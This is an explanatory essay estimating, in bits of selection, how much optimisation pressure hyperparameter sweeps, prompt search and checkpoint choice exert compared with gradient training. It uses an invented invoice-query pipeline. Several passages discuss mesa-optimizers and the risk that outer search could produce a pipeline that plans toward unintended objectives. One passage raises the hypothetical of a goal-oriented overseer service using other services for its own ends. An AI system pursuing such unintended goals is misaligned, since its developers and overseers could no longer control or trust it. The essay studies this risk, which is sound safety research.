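# How much optimization pressure do hyperparameter sweeps, prompt search and model selection exert compared with gradient training?

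## What is outer search, and how does it differ from gradient training?

Developers usually optimise an AI system in two ways. Gradient training sets the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it turns an input into an output. Outer search is a cruder process in which developers try variants of a trained or trainable system, score each one and keep those that score best, without sending gradients through the system. The variants may differ in a training setting, the wording of a prompt, the way components connect, or which saved copy of the model goes into use.

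The comparison matters for AI safety because some researchers in the field expect that strong enough optimisation can produce a system that itself plans toward an objective, possibly one that nobody intended. The best-known work on this concerns gradient training. But many AI products are pipelines of several AI components joined to do one job, and developers tune each pipeline as a whole by outer search. Whether that tuning carries a similar risk depends a good deal on how much optimisation pressure it exerts.

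### The two loops

Gradient training adjusts a model's weights in small steps. At each step, a program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how fast the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A model with eight billion weights gets eight billion separate corrections at every step, using only a few times the computation needed to run the model once, and training may take many thousands of steps. Reinforcement learning also counts as gradient training when the algorithm converts the feedback into a direction for every weight, even if the feedback on an attempt is a single reward.

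An outer search picks a variant, runs it on a set of test cases and gets back a score. Unlike a gradient, the score doesn't show which settings to change or in which direction. Developers still use outer search because many choices are discrete and have no gradient. For example, a retriever returns five documents or six, a prompt contains one word or another, and a checking step is either included or left out. Developers who rent a model through a company's interface also often can't access its weights to train them.

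Two quantities limit what such a search can do. The evaluation budget is the number of variants it can score. The degrees of freedom are the independent choices it can make, whether of settings, prompt tokens or (for gradient training) weights. The variants come from a proposer, which may be chance, a human or a language model. A proposer with prior information about what good prompts look like contributes something that the scores did not supply. Some searches fix their whole list of variants in advance, while an adaptive search uses earlier scores to choose what to try next.

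The loops also often differ in what they measure. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, describes a similar nesting in markets and biology, where a slow outer loss, such as bankruptcy or death, constrains a fast inner process. In its account, the outer loss uses samples inefficiently but reflects the ground truth, while the inner process learns efficiently from a measure that may be misguided. An AI pipeline fits this pattern only partly. The score in an outer search usually measures performance on the intended job more directly than the training loss does, but it is still a proxy for what users want, and it constrains training much less than bankruptcy constrains a company.

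Outer search can be confused with the "outer algorithm" in Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, which is gradient descent itself. Byrnes calls the trained model the "inner algorithm". Outer search is one level further out than gradient descent. It picks settings, gradient training sets the weights under those settings, and the trained model then does its own computation whenever somebody uses it.

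### An example: the invoice-query pipeline

At a hypothetical company, staff use an AI system to ask questions about archived invoices, such as whether the company paid a timber supplier in March and how much tax the bill included. A retriever picks out the documents most likely to be relevant. A language model with eight billion weights reads them and drafts an answer. A checker compares the figures in the draft with those in the documents, then either passes the answer on or returns it for another attempt.

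The developers have given the language model further gradient training on past invoices and saved 20 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at successive points in that training. An accountant has written correct answers to 400 questions that were not used in the training. The validation metric, the held-out score that an outer search uses to compare variants, is the share of these 400 questions that the pipeline answers correctly. The developers then run three searches. These figures are invented, and the last column of the table is calculated from them.

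| Search | What varies | Variants scored | Runs of the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter sweep | Settings such as the number of documents retrieved, the randomness of the model's wording and the strictness of the checker | 200 | 80,000 |
| Prompt search | The written instructions to the language model | 1,000 | 400,000 |
| Checkpoint choice | Which saved copy of the weights to use | 20 | 8,000 |

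A hyperparameter is a setting that developers choose, unlike a weight, which the model learns. Some hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (the size of the steps in gradient training), take much more compute to sweep than those in the table, because each new value requires a new training run.

The searches score 1,220 variants when run one after another. Trying every combination of configuration, prompt and checkpoint would mean four million variants and 1.6 billion runs of the pipeline, so the developers vary one at a time and hold the other two fixed. They could miss a good combination this way, such as a prompt that works badly with the current checkpoint but very well with another.

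Suppose one configuration answers 331 cases correctly and another answers 338. The search keeps the second. Someone who sees only these totals cannot tell that the first handled foreign currencies better, or that most errors came from the retriever. A developer can learn much more by reading the wrong answers, and a language model can also use them if it receives them before writing the next prompts. Outer search therefore receives only scores in its plain form, but it receives more information when the developer or model proposing the next configuration also sees the wrong answers.

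### Selection and control

We would normally say that both the sweep and the finished pipeline optimise something. The sweep looks for a good configuration, and the pipeline's checker keeps returning drafts until the figures match. Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that these are different kinds of process and that confusing them leads to mistakes.

Selection compares candidates and keeps the best. Demski's standard case is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly alters a candidate solution and becomes less likely to accept bad alterations as it runs. It can construct any candidate in its search space, it gets feedback on each candidate it tries, an early attempt does not change the quality of a later one, and only the final output matters. The most basic form of selection is a filter, which accepts some items and rejects others. Demski regards a filter as a limited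 optimiser because it has a single round, whereas natural selection gets much of its power from repetition. All of the invoice company's searches are selection, and the choice among 20 checkpoints is close to a filter.

Control means acting toward a goal at run time. A heat-seeking missile has sensors and can steer, but it flies only once, so it cannot try a path, note the result and go back. Each adjustment affects both the outcome and which adjustments remain possible. The same is true, less dramatically, of a thermostat, and of the invoice pipeline once staff rely on its answers.

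In selection, the set of candidates and the scoring rule are both explicit, so one can measure optimization in bits by comparing the winner with a candidate drawn at random. A controller takes only one path, so judging how much it achieved requires deciding what would have happened without it, and Demski sees no uniquely correct baseline for that.

Selection and control can also nest inside each other. A chess program is a controller because every move counts toward the game, but it selects each move by examining many possible continuations and rating them. Demski calls running a selection process inside a control process the best way we know of building very powerful controllers. Conversely, a clever search algorithm, such as an adaptive search over invoice prompts, is itself a controller, because it has to decide which candidate to test next and each test uses up budget that it cannot recover.

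Demski gives no formal definition. He considers drawing the line between offline processes, where only the end result matters, and online ones, where each outcome along the way counts, but then gives a counterexample. Natural selection is clearly selection, yet it looks more like an online process. He ends the essay still "somewhat confused", but the rough distinction is enough to state the problem. Outer search is selection that happens during development, and the worry is about the kind of controller it might produce.

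### Goal-directed structure and mesa-optimizers

A system has goal-directed structure if it contains machinery that compares possible actions by how well they serve an objective and acts on the result. The chess program has this structure because its programmers wrote a procedure that rates moves and plays the best one. A simple thermostat does not, because it turns on the heating when the temperature falls below the target without comparing alternatives.

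The definition concerns what happens inside a system, so good results don't prove that a system meets it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, illustrates this with a bottle cap. People optimised the cap to keep water in the bottle, and it does so very reliably, but it runs no optimisation algorithm itself.

A mesa-optimizer is a learned model that itself runs an optimisation process, so training has produced goal-directed structure inside it. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, gives the example of a model that must output a path through one long maze. The model could memorise every turn, or it could contain a general procedure for finding paths, which would make it a mesa-optimizer and let it solve mazes it never met in training. Both versions would solve the training maze and earn the same score. In tic-tac-toe,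 by contrast, simple rules are enough for perfect play, so training need not produce a search. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. They added that it would be hard to tell whether a given model is one, because researchers can see so little of what happens inside neural networks and because "optimizer" has no precise and general definition.

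Demski thinks this definition leaves out too much. A plant achieves complicated ends in a complicated environment without any explicit search, as far as anyone can tell, and a guided missile may steer by fixed formulas. He thinks systems become agent-like at some point before they contain a search. That seems right as a warning, since a system could do harm without meeting the narrower definition, though that definition at least gives investigators something to look for.

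It also applies to pipelines. Suppose one setting in the invoice sweep makes the language model draft five answers, and the pipeline then sends out the one the checker rates highest. With that setting on, the pipeline compares possible outputs by an objective and acts on the result, which is a minimal form of goal-directed structure. The sweep introduced this structure by turning on a single option, but a developer wrote the mechanism and included it among the sweep's options. The mechanism's objective applies only to the current answer.

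### Where the question comes from

The question about pipelines goes back to *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 technical report by Eric Drexler from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It proposed thinking of superintelligence as many AI services, each performing a bounded task with bounded resources. Much earlier writing had instead imagined a single rational agent pursuing a goal across the whole future. Drexler's main example is a translation system, which could draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering but still only translate text. A large enough collection of services, including one that develops new services, could cover the full range of tasks without a central agent. Drexler already counted gradient-free hyperparameter search among the tools for developing services, with humans defining the search space.

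He gave several reasons why such a collection would not amount to one big agent. There is no standard way to combine the goals of separate agents into one, and services can compete with or criticise each other. He also argued that strong optimisation for a bounded task narrows a system, because abilities the task does not need use resources, much as a race car cannot carry a load of passengers. This argument requires an objective that is limited in scope and penalises waste and side effects. The invoice company's metric is limited in scope, but it counts correct answers and penalises nothing. If the company tuned the same pipeline on the amount of money saved each quarter, the scope would also be much less limited.

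Drexler warned that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. He noted that evolutionary pressure had produced powerful agents from lesser cognitive systems, and called for study of the conditions under which this could happen. Richard Ngo discussed the model with him at length, and *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which Ngo wrote, lists among the model's research priorities the question of which combinations of architectures, tasks and selection pressures could produce risky behaviour. Ngo himself worried that, because combining many modules to do new tasks well is difficult, developers might train an overseer service to do it, and that a goal-oriented overseer could use all the other services for its own ends. He guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, in which case they would disagree about whether that design could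 compete.

Outer search might also turn a pipeline of services into an optimizer, without anyone training an overseer. Developers adjust the whole system, including its prompts and the connections between its parts, until some outcome metric improves. The metric applies to the whole system, even if each part learned only a narrow task. If the adjustments happened to favour arrangements that plan toward the outcome, the pipeline would become an optimizer, even though the division into services had kept its parts from being optimizers.

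Drexler revisited his report four years later in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*. He judged that its abstract model fitted reality quite well, although technology based on large language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. He also stressed that the services model had always allowed for dangerous superintelligent agents to emerge "with relative ease". Language models matter for outer search because the middle component of the invoice pipeline is now a general model that can already write plans when prompted.

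One position is that outer search supplies too few bits of selection (a measure of how rare the result would be among unselected variants) to design an agent. Byrnes's remark that hyperparameter searches merely adjust a handful of settings in an algorithm humans wrote supports this view. The other position is that a few bits are enough when the parts are already capable, because the search only has to find the prompt or the connection that puts their abilities to use.

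## How can the strength of a search be measured in bits?

Whether outer search supplies too few bits to design an agent depends on how one counts the bits. The usual method, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), requires a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a reference distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome when nothing is optimising. For an outer search, the validation metric provides the ordering, and the reference distribution is the distribution of variants that developers would get without selection.

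### Yudkowsky's measure

To measure a result, add up the probabilities of all the outcomes that rank at least as high as it does, and call the total p. The bits of selection are then

−log₂ p

A result is worth one bit if half of the reference distribution equals or beats it, and each further halving of that share, p, adds another bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second best of eight outcomes. If all eight are equally likely, p is a quarter and the result is worth two bits. Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) quotes an example in which a one-in-a-million solution is worth 19.9 bits.

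Yudkowsky takes a logarithm because the probabilities get so small. In his example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also let us add the bits from independent searches. If one random configuration in 8 is as good as the company's choice (3 bits), and one random prompt in 32 is as good as its prompt (5 bits), then one random pair in 256 is as good in both respects (8 bits).

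In the invoice-query example, the sweep kept a configuration that answered 338 of the 400 questions. If one in 128 random configurations answers 338 or more, choosing the winner represents 7 bits of selection. The developers don't know this share, because they have scored only 200 configurations. But when a search draws variants at random, the number of draws alone determines how rare the winner will typically be.

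### Three figures for the best of N

The simplest outer search draws N variants at random, scores them and keeps the best. AI researchers call this best-of-N sampling and mostly apply it to a language model's answers. The model writes N answers to the same question, and a second model, trained to predict human preferences, picks one. The same mathematics applies to N prompts or N configurations.

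For N = 1,000, one can reasonably put the strength of this search at 9.97, 10.8 or 8.5 bits, depending on what one wants to know.

The figure of 9.97 is log₂ 1,000. It corresponds to the average share of the reference distribution that beats the winner, which is 1 in N + 1 if no two variants tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves the matching result for language models, that the winner beats a fresh random answer with probability at most N/(N + 1).

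The expected bits of selection are higher, at 10.8, because some runs happen to include a one-in-100,000 variant, worth 16.6 bits, and raise the average. To calculate it exactly, let p be the share of variants at least as good as a randomly chosen one. This share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so −ln p follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The lifetimes of light bulbs that fail at random, without wearing out, follow the same kind of distribution, so the best of 1,000 variants corresponds to the longest-lasting of 1,000 bulbs. If the bulbs have a mean lifetime of one year, then on average the first failure comes after 1/1,000 of a year, the second takes another 1/999, and so on, until the last bulb burns for a full year after the others have failed. The longest lifetime therefore averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 years. This sum is the harmonic number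 H₁₀₀₀, about 7.49, and dividing it by ln 2 converts it to 10.8 bits.

Any excess over log₂ N bits, where N is the run's search budget, is due to luck. The probability that a run exceeds log₂ N by at least k bits is at most 2⁻ᵏ, so fewer than one run in a thousand exceeds it by ten bits or more.

The figure of 8.5 bits is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it compares the winners of many best-of-1,000 searches with single random draws. If every winner came from the top thousandth of the reference distribution, and was equally likely to come from anywhere within it, the divergence would be exactly log₂ 1,000. In fact about 37% of winners fall outside the top thousandth, because 1,000 random draws often miss it, and this brings the figure down. The formula is

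KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N nats

which gives 5.91 nats, or 8.5 bits, for N = 1,000.

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound and can be far too high. In their simple example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 scores higher. Best-of-N almost always returns 1 once N is large, but its divergence from the original model never exceeds one bit, while the formula grows without limit. The formula works well when the same output rarely turns up twice. By their bound, it overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. For 200 draws from 16.8 million equally likely configurations with no tied scores, that is less than 0.005 nats.

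*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound more generally, in a way that connects it to the light bulbs. The proof replaces each score with an exponential variable of the same rank, which is the −ln p used above. The divergence between the largest of N exponential variables and a single one is exactly ln N − (N − 1)/N. Converting the variables back into scores and then into outputs can lose information but can't add any, so the true divergence never exceeds this formula. The two are equal if every output has its own score and the scores vary continuously. Accuracy on 400 questions can take only 401 values, so the invoice company's searches will produce ties and their true divergences will be somewhat lower.

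The expected bits of selection are the right figure for Yudkowsky's measure. The KL divergence is more useful for comparing outer search with reinforcement learning, because researchers already use it to measure how far reinforcement learning has moved a language model. For rough estimates, log₂ N is good enough, since the three figures never differ by more than about 2.3 bits.

### How much improvement the bits buy

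Suppose the scores of random variants follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected best of N draws, in standard deviations above the mean:

(0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴

The formula holds for N from 2 to 100 million. Because of the double logarithm, the best score rises extremely slowly. The table shows exact values, rounded, and the formula matches them to within about 0.01. Everything in the table is calculated from standard formulas, not measured in experiments.

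| Variants drawn (N) | log₂ N | KL divergence, bits | Expected bits of selection | Expected best, in standard deviations | Mroueh's ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 | 2.02 | 4.23 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 5.22 | 7.48 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 8.52 | 10.80 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 18.49 | 20.76 | 4.86 | 5.06 |

Suppose the accuracy of random prompts in the invoice pipeline has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, or six questions out of 400. The best of 1,000 prompts would be about 4.9 points better than average. With a million prompts, the company could expect a gain of 7.3 points, which is 2.4 more, but it would need 400 million runs of the pipeline instead of 400,000.

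Mroueh's ceiling, in the last column, applies to any method that moves the outputs away from the reference distribution, including reinforcement learning. If extreme scores are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average gain can't exceed σ√(2·KL), where KL is the divergence in nats. At the same divergence from the same starting model, gradient training and best-of-N have the same limit on average gain, although gradient training may be able to go much further from the starting model.

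The gain is larger only if extreme scores are more common in the reference distribution. If the scores followed an exponential distribution, the best of 1,000 would average 6.49 standard deviations above the mean, twice the normal figure, and the gain would rise in proportion to the bits instead of their square root. We don't know in general which kind of distribution a pipeline's variants have. A prompt that occasionally makes the model do something quite different would give a heavier tail than small changes of wording.

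Slow returns also appear when a search looks for combinations. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers plans made of several components. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of components. If the value of a good plan grows only in proportion to the number of components, searching for longer brings logarithmic returns. The essay questions whether gains are equal at every scale. A search can also do better than logarithmic returns if it doesn't have to find the whole combination at once.

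### Why log₂ N is not a ceiling for adaptive search

Imagine a lock with 100 dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, and a display that shows how many dials are at the right digit. Someone who spins all the dials at random 1,000 times will get about 20 right in the best attempt. If they instead work on one dial at a time, trying all ten digits and keeping the one that gives the highest count, they will open the lock in the same 1,000 attempts.

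A random setting has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of opening the lock, so opening it counts as 332 bits of optimization. Each round was a best-of-10 search that contributed only 3.32 bits, but the bits accumulated because every round started from the last winner and varied it. The random search made the same number of attempts and got about 10 bits.

This is the main reason a small evaluation budget does not by itself make outer search weak. If a prompt search could repeat a best-of-10 step 100 times, with as much useful variation around each winner as there was at the start, it would gain 154 standard deviations instead of 3.24. No real prompt search does this. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so a search that starts at 331 correct answers out of 400 can improve at most 69 times.

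Searching the lock one dial at a time works because the display gives partial credit and a correct dial stays correct when the other dials move. If the display showed only "open" or "closed", working dial by dial would be useless, and a thousand attempts at 10¹⁰⁰ combinations would almost certainly fail in any order. If the dials were not independent, a digit that looked best in round 3 might be wrong by round 50. The choices in a pipeline are probably partly independent. The number of retrieved documents and the strictness of the checker may be nearly separate choices, but the effect of one sentence in a prompt often depends on the other sentences.

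In this favourable arrangement, 1,000 evaluations can achieve 332 bits. That is neither typical nor the theoretical maximum, which depends on how much information the scores can carry.

### The ceiling from the scores

One can derive that maximum by imagining that the company runs a copy of its prompt search without access to the metric. Whenever the original would measure a score, the copy instead receives one of the B possible values from a random number generator. The copy is otherwise identical to the original, including any random numbers that the search itself uses.

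If the first made-up score happens to equal the true one, the copy goes on to the same second prompt as the original. If all N made-up scores are right, it tries the same prompts in the same order and returns the same winner. The chance of this is 1 in Bᴺ. A process that knows nothing about the metric therefore reaches the result at least once in Bᴺ runs, and the true scores can have contributed at most

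N log₂ B bits

This holds for any search, adaptive or not, that gets information about the metric only through scores. The reference distribution is the output of the blind copy, so the calculation separately counts any prior information the proposer has about good prompts.

Accuracy on 400 questions has 401 possible values, from 0 to 400 correct, so each evaluation can supply at most log₂ 401 ≈ 8.65 bits, and 1,000 evaluations can supply at most about 8,650. A pass-or-fail score supplies at most one bit per evaluation, and the same limit applies to pass-or-fail rewards in reinforcement learning.

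For a list of prompts fixed in advance, the same method gives a much lower answer. The blind copy only has to guess which of the 1,000 prompts won, without guessing their scores, so it will be right once in 1,000 tries. The search receives thousands of bits about the metric but uses only about ten of them to pick the winner. An adaptive search can use more, because earlier scores also determine which prompts it can choose from later.

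Computer scientists use the same reasoning to prove that certain searches must take a long time. Carola Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, describes a theorem for problems where the target could be any member of a set S and each query has at most k possible answers. Any search that always succeeds on such a problem needs at least log_k |S| − 1 queries, rounded up. *Lower Bounds on the Oracle Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (2014) develops a general version that covers algorithms that adapt their queries to earlier answers and algorithms that sometimes fail.

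These limits apply to the best conceivable search, and practical searches fall well short of them. Doerr notes that the argument works best when all possible answers are equally likely, which they aren't in the invoice pipeline. If accuracies scatter around the average with a standard deviation of six questions, a score carries about 4.6 bits instead of 8.65, and noise reduces what it reveals about a variant's true quality. Many algorithms also discard information. For example, a search that only checks whether the new prompt beats the current best gets at most one bit per evaluation.

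The ceiling is higher, however, if the search gets more than a score. A record of which of the 400 questions the pipeline got right has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible forms, so it can carry up to 400 bits per evaluation, and the text of the wrong answers can carry more.

### The ceiling from degrees of freedom

A search's options limit how strongly it can select. Suppose the invoice company's sweep covers eight settings with eight levels each, giving 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, combinations. If the reference distribution makes them equally likely, choosing the single best combination provides 24 bits of selection, and further searching can't find anything rarer.

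That estimate is generous, because combinations that score the same count as equally good. If only three of the eight settings affect accuracy, combinations that differ only in the other five tie, and the sweep can't get above 9 bits. But if all eight settings affect accuracy independently, an adaptive sweep could find the best combination by testing eight levels of each setting in turn. That would take 64 evaluations, well within the company's budget of 200.

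The number of possible prompts is far larger. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 100 free tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts, so specifying one takes about 1,660 bits. If each evaluation returned one of 401 scores, then by the theorem that Doerr describes, a search would need at least 192 evaluations to identify an arbitrary prompt. The invoice company can run 1,000, which is enough in principle to specify a complete prompt several times over. In practice, scores don't identify prompts this efficiently. Most random strings of tokens are gibberish and score about equally badly, so each evaluation would provide almost no information to a search that started from them.

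The next table applies the three limits to the invoice pipeline, an invented example. Its figures are in bits and are calculated by assuming eight settings with eight levels each and prompts of 100 free tokens.

| Search | Variants scored | List fixed in advance (log₂ N) | Ceiling from the scores | Ceiling from degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter sweep | 200 | 7.6 | 1,729 | 24 |
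| Prompt search | 1,000 | 10.0 | 8,647 | 1,661 |
| Checkpoint choice | 20 | 4.3 | 173 | 4.3 |
| Total | 1,220 | 21.9 | 10,550 | 1,689 |

If none of the searches adapts to its own scores, the company gets about 22 bits in total, which is log₂ of the four million possible combinations, even though it scored only 1,220 variants.

Adding the bits this way measures how rare it is for a random pipeline to have a configuration, prompt and checkpoint that are each as good as the chosen ones. If the company cares only about overall accuracy, a better prompt can make up for a worse checkpoint, so more random pipelines count as equally good. If the three choices also contribute independently, with normal distributions of the same spread, the pipeline's total score corresponds to about 18 bits, not 22. Both figures are small compared with what the prompt search could reach if it were adaptive.

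Of the outer searches in the table, only the prompt search could reach hundreds of bits, and whether it does depends on how well it can build on earlier winning prompts. Choosing a checkpoint can contribute at most 4.3 bits here, and the sweep at most 24, even with an unlimited budget.

### The choice of reference distribution

Critics of Yudkowsky's measure have mostly attacked the reference distribution, because changing it can give the same result almost any number of bits. Suppose the company adds a ninth setting to its sweep, with eight levels, seven of which crash the pipeline. The share of random configurations that match the old winner falls to an eighth of what it was, so the winner's score rises by three bits, although neither the pipeline nor the difficulty of finding it has really changed. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the figure seems to depend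 mostly on the size of the problem space, and suggested calling it a "factor" instead of a power.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes a deeper version of the objection, using an example with two buttons. One button produces the best possible world and the other produces a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits because its outcome is much rarer, but both are equally easy to press. One could try to fix this with a reference distribution that makes easily reached outcomes more likely, so that a taco is more likely in Berkeley than in a desert. But the commenter thinks that finding the right distribution is "the entire problem, basically", because it requires already knowing which things are easy.

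I think this is a serious objection to using bits as a universal scale for intelligence, but a much weaker one for outer search. In outer search, the reference distribution can be one the developers sample from, which is whatever their proposer produces before selection. Two searches with the same proposer and the same metric are then directly comparable. The number of bits still depends on the proposer, as it should. A good 100-token prompt might represent hundreds of bits relative to random tokens, but only 10 relative to the language model that drafted the company's 1,000 candidates. The difference comes from the language model's earlier training, so it shouldn't be attributed to the outer search.

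Yudkowsky expected that exact values could not be calculated for most real problems, and offered the measure as a standard to aim for. For a pipeline, one can often get closer to exact values, as long as every figure is given with its reference distribution.

### Rarity, improvement and effort

The measure also doesn't reflect how much better a result is. Armstrong points out that an AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and that such an AI would be nothing to fear. Similarly, expanding the prompt search from 1,000 to a million prompts adds ten bits but only 2.4 points of accuracy.

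Some commenters on Armstrong's post replied that this is a fact about the problem, not a fault in the measure. If half of all solutions achieve at least 99% of the maximum, one bit of search is enough to reach that level, and the next hundred bits can add at most the last 1%. That seems right, but then you can't tell from the number of bits alone whether a search made a practical difference.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include the size of the improvement in the measure. It uses utilities, which are numbers that represent how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so a sound measure must not depend on the choice of either. The post's first attempt compares each outcome's utility with that of the worst outcome, but adding a disaster that has no chance of happening can then push the measure as close to zero as one likes. Another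 approach, from John Wentworth, turns utilities into a probability distribution, so that maximising utility is equivalent to minimising a number of bits. Doubling the scale of the utilities also doubles the bits, however, and the post ends without a satisfactory measure.

Outer search avoids most of this trouble because its metric already has a unit. The invoice company can report that it applied 10 bits of selection and got 19 more correct answers. Mroueh's bound relates the two numbers if the company knows how common extreme scores are among unselected variants.

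The remaining objection is that bits don't measure effort. An exhaustive search through every possible prompt would earn the maximum number of bits, although it is the least intelligent method available. A commenter on Armstrong's post compares subtraction, which any pocket calculator can do, with logic puzzles for which nobody knows a fast general method. If the two tasks are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at both, a correct answer earns the same number of bits in each.

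Armstrong defends the measure by applying it to whole systems, including their hardware and the time available. An exhaustive search that runs out of time achieves little, so it scores low. He accepts that the measure doesn't work for an algorithm in the abstract. In replies to comments, Yudkowsky says he wants to measure how small a target something hits, and he treats the work of hitting it as a separate matter. A later commenter suggests reserving "power" for the result and "effort" or "pressure" for the amount of searching, which seems a useful distinction.

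The invoice company's prompt search used 400,000 runs of the pipeline to get about 10 bits, an average of 40,000 runs per bit. In a random search, though, each further bit takes as many runs as all the previous bits together. An adaptive search that went as well as the one on the lock would get 332 bits from the same 400,000 runs, or about 1,200 runs per bit, and later bits would take no more runs than earlier ones. So the number of evaluations is a poor measure of a search's strength unless one also knows whether the search can build on its own results.

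### How much control can a few bits unlock?

Bits of selection describe only how rare the chosen variant was. Equally rare variants can differ very widely in how much they can do once somebody uses them.

Suppose a random 50-bit password protects a machine with a million switches, which a user can set in any pattern once the password is entered. A user who doesn't know the password has one chance in 2⁵⁰ of guessing it, so on average that user controls about a billionth of a bit. A user who learns the password controls a million bits. By Yudkowsky's measure, though, learning the password counts for at most 50 bits, because a blind guess would have succeeded once in 2⁵⁰ attempts. Learning even a one-bit password roughly doubles a user's average control.

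The two figures are compatible because the 50 bits measure selection, while the million bits measure control in roughly Demski's sense, the ability to steer what happens at run time. One bit of information about the metric can add at most one bit of selection, by the same guessing argument that gave the ceiling on scores, but this limit does not apply to control.

Locks may be unusual in that a small amount of information gives access to large capabilities, but a trained language model could be similar, since a short prompt can determine which of its existing abilities it uses. Ten bits of prompt selection would be far too few to specify a planning procedure from scratch, but they could be enough to find a prompt that makes the model use one it already has, if about one in a thousand of the proposer's prompts does so.

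## How much selection does gradient training exert?

We can measure gradient training on the same scale, with untrained networks as the reference distribution. Before training, a program sets every weight at random, usually by drawing it from a bell curve centred on zero. In principle, it could draw the finished network by luck. If the chance of this is p, training has exerted −log₂ p bits of selection.

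### The chance of drawing a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated this chance at roughly one in 10 to the power of 360 million for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. Multiplying 360 million by log₂ 10 gives about 1.2 billion bits.

Scherlis and Belrose estimated this figure by measuring the region around the trained weights in which a network still behaves like the original, because drawing networks at random until one matched would be infeasible. They counted two networks as alike if their predictions differed by less than 0.01 nats of KL divergence, averaged over 20 passages of text. They picked many random directions from the trained weights and searched along each one for the distance at which the difference reached that limit.

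Those distances give the size of the region. The area of a flat shape depends on the average of its squared radius, and in n dimensions the volume depends on the average of the radius to the power n. Weighting each point by how likely the starting program is to draw it then turns the volume into a probability.

### Why 1.2 billion bits is an upper estimate

This method tends to underestimate the region's volume and therefore overestimate the number of bits. With 31 million dimensions, a direction in which the region extends 1% further contributes about 10¹³⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as much to the average, so nearly all of the volume lies along rare, long directions that a random sample misses. Similarly, measuring a needle from its centre in random directions would underestimate its volume, because almost none of those directions run along its length.

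Scherlis and Belrose reduced the problem by favouring directions in which the model's behaviour changes slowly, which they found using records that Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps. This raised their estimate of the region's volume, but they say it is still unclear how close the estimate is to the true value. Any large error is very likely an underestimate, because the chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10ᵐ.

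The figure also exceeds the number of bits needed to store the model. Storing 31 million weights at 32 bits each takes 0.99 billion bits, and that file specifies the network completely. Some of the excess could reflect real selection, because training can push weights to values that random initialization would almost never produce. A weight ten standard deviations from the mean, for example, accounts for about 76 bits. But describing the model's useful structure can't take more bits than the file that contains all of it.

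Scherlis and Belrose's count is also narrower than Yudkowsky's measure, which includes every outcome at least as good as the one achieved. They counted only networks that behave almost exactly like this one and sit in the same region, which excludes networks that predict text equally well but make different mistakes. Good performance must therefore require fewer bits than this particular behaviour. The 0.01-nat limit matters less. In their measurements, the volume grew roughly as the limit to the power n/2, so a limit ten times looser would remove about 51 million bits, or 4% of the total.

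A model can contain more bits and still be worse. Scherlis and Belrose also trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by rewarding it during training for doing badly on a set of held-out images. The poisoned network occupied a smaller region, so by this measure it contained more bits, but the extra bits described its overfitting and it generalised worse.

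### Guess and Check

Random selection could in principle replace gradient training. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues tried this with an algorithm called Guess and Check, which draws networks at random until one fits the training data well enough. According to Scherlis and Belrose's summary of the results, the networks it found for very simple tasks generalised about as well as those produced by gradient descent.

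The algorithm's drawback is the amount of computation it needs. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), which uses the same algorithm, gives a baseline in which a random function has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of labelling n yes-or-no examples correctly. Each further example therefore doubles the expected number of guesses. A computer testing a billion networks a second would reach about 55 bits of selection in a year.

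Real networks can do better than that baseline because they are not random functions. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the success of Guess and Check to the architecture, which makes most settings of the weights implement simple functions. This gives a random network a better chance of fitting a simple task. The same bias can hurt, since many random networks give one answer to everything, and with only a few examples that can be worse than tossing coins. The number of bits therefore depends on how well the architecture suits the task.

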